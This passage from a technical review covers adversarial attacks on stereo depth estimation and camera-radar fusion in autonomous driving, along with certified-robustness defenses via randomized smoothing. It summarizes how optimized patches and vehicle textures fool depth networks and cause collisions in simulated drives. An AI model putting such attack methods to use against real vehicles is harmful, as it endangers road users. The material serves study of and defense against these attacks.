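A repeating pattern gives many good matches, the same weakness that makes striped patches effective against FlowNetC. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that plain repetition is not enough in a small patch. In one example, RAFT-Stereo, the stereo version of RAFT, estimated the distance to a repeating patch as 7.1 meters when it was 7 meters away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 meters.

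They then optimized the pattern and its gaps together to make the network estimate zero disparity between the two views, which corresponds to infinite distance. With KITTI's cameras, a patch 5 meters away has a disparity of about 76 pixels. The optimized patches caused average errors of 66 pixels on RAFT-Stereo and 69 on STTR, a transformer-based network, so they erased most of the disparity. A patch made for one older network also worked on the four others, whereas monocular patches often work poorly on networks they weren't made for.

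The effect was weaker when Xing and colleagues printed the patches and photographed them. They attribute this to the lighting and the imprecise position of the phone, which took the left and right images separately. The patches also disrupted an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, but for this test they show only depth maps and report no error measurements.

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* follows an attack from the depth estimate through to collisions, using a texture that covers a whole vehicle. The optimization divides the vehicle into an upper and a lower part and moves the estimated depth of each towards that of the background around it. Across five stereo networks, the share of the vehicle's pixels that stood out clearly from the background fell from 57–79% to 6–8%. In simulated drives with Apollo, an open-source driving system, the vehicle behind collided with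 the textured one in 62–76% of runs and never with an ordinary one. Older flat patterns for stereo caused collisions in 4–17% of runs. Much of the effect remained when the texture was printed for a 1:30 model car, where 7–10% of the pixels stood out, compared with 40–56% without the texture.

### Radar and the weight of the camera

Radar measures distance without relying on appearance, so a printed pattern can't mislead it in the same way. But it returns only a few points per scene, which fusion networks combine with the camera image to produce a full depth map. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how these networks respond when one sensor is corrupted. They used blur, a simulated extra lens and altered radar points, none of which was optimized against a network.

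The table gives the average absolute depth error in meters for three fusion networks on nuScenes. The last column shows the error before and after the radar distances were corrupted by 200%.

| Network | Clean | Mild motion blur | Strong motion blur | Strongest lens | Corrupted radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PDA | 0.83 | 1.23 | 2.28 | 1.75 | 0.88 → 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave | 2.04 | 7.16 | 10.42 | 7.74 | 2.04 → 2.31 |
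| DORN | 2.38 | 4.87 | 10.33 | 4.20 | 2.26 → 2.64 |

Blurring the image did far more harm than corrupting the radar. The 251% increase in depth error that Zhou and colleagues report for even the mildest motion blur applies only to Cam&mmWave. The increase was 48% for RC-PDA and 104% for DORN.

They attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. The networks discard radar points that don't fit the image well and give uncertain ones little weight. This protects them from bad radar data, but it also means good radar data can do little to correct a bad image. If an attack makes a car look 40 meters away, the network may treat a correct radar reading of 20 meters as the outlier.

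The study is only indirect evidence about patches, because blur removes information, whereas an optimized attack adds false information that can look perfectly sharp. It does show that feeding a sensor's data into a network is different from using that sensor as an independent check.

A system could instead keep the two distances separate and brake for the shorter one. A patch that makes a car look farther away would then have no effect as long as the radar detects the car. However, this would cause more unnecessary braking, because an attacker could trigger it with a false obstacle in only one sensor.

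### What a certificate would guarantee

All the defenses so far rest on tests, and a stronger attack may still break them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For a network that outputs one number, such as the distance to a car, it has this form:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R

If g(x) is 20 meters and ε is 1 meter, no perturbation of size R or less can move the estimate outside the range from 19 to 21 meters. The certificate guarantees that the estimate is stable, not that it is accurate, so it is still valid if the car is really 15 meters away.

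Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive such certificates with randomized smoothing. The program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network f on each, and uses the average output as the prediction g. Averaging limits how quickly g can change. If C is the variance of the outputs under noise, the certified radius is at least

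R = σ √( log(1 + ε²/C) )

For example, with σ = 0.25, ε = 1 meter and outputs that vary by about 1 meter, R is 0.25 × √(log 2) ≈ 0.21. Zhang and Frank obtain larger radii by also estimating G, the length of the gradient of g. The largest possible shift at radius R is then

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G

and the program searches for the largest R that keeps this below ε. With G = 1 in the same example, R rises to about 0.24.

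In their main experiments, a model predicts a single number from a small image. For the rotation of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier method. For a person's age, with a tolerance of 6 years, it was 2.15, compared with 0.82. In a separate check on the digits, the perturbations that pushed the prediction outside the tolerance were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius, so the certificates are conservative, but in 2 of 100 cases an attack succeeded inside the certified radius. The program estimates C and G from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

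A certified radius of R = 0.24 covers very little in a driving image. In a color image of 384 by 1280 pixels, changing every value by one gray level gives a perturbation of size 4.8, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives √3 ≈ 1.7. Both are outside the radius, and a printed patch is far outside it. Certified defenses against patches exist for image classifiers, but Scheurer and colleagues note that they often bring smaller improvements.

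A full depth map also has 491,520 values at this resolution, and a flow field has twice as many. The same noisy copies could be used for every pixel, but the guarantees would all have to hold at once. Under a simple bound, keeping the risk of any false certificate in the depth map at 10% means limiting the risk for each pixel to about 1 in 5 million. Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, which is least reliable at such extreme probabilities. Averaging would also blur the map at the edges of objects. If noise makes a pixel's estimate switch between a car at 10 meters and a wall at 40 meters, the average may be 25 meters, although neither object is at that distance.

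Computation is another obstacle. The age experiment ran the network on 5,000 noisy copies of each image, which would mean 150,000 runs per second for video at 30 frames per second.

Certifying one distance per obstacle is a more realistic goal than certifying a whole depth map. The program could use the median depth inside a car's outline as its single output and apply the existing certification method to it. That would still require a fixed outline or a separate guarantee for the detector that finds the car.
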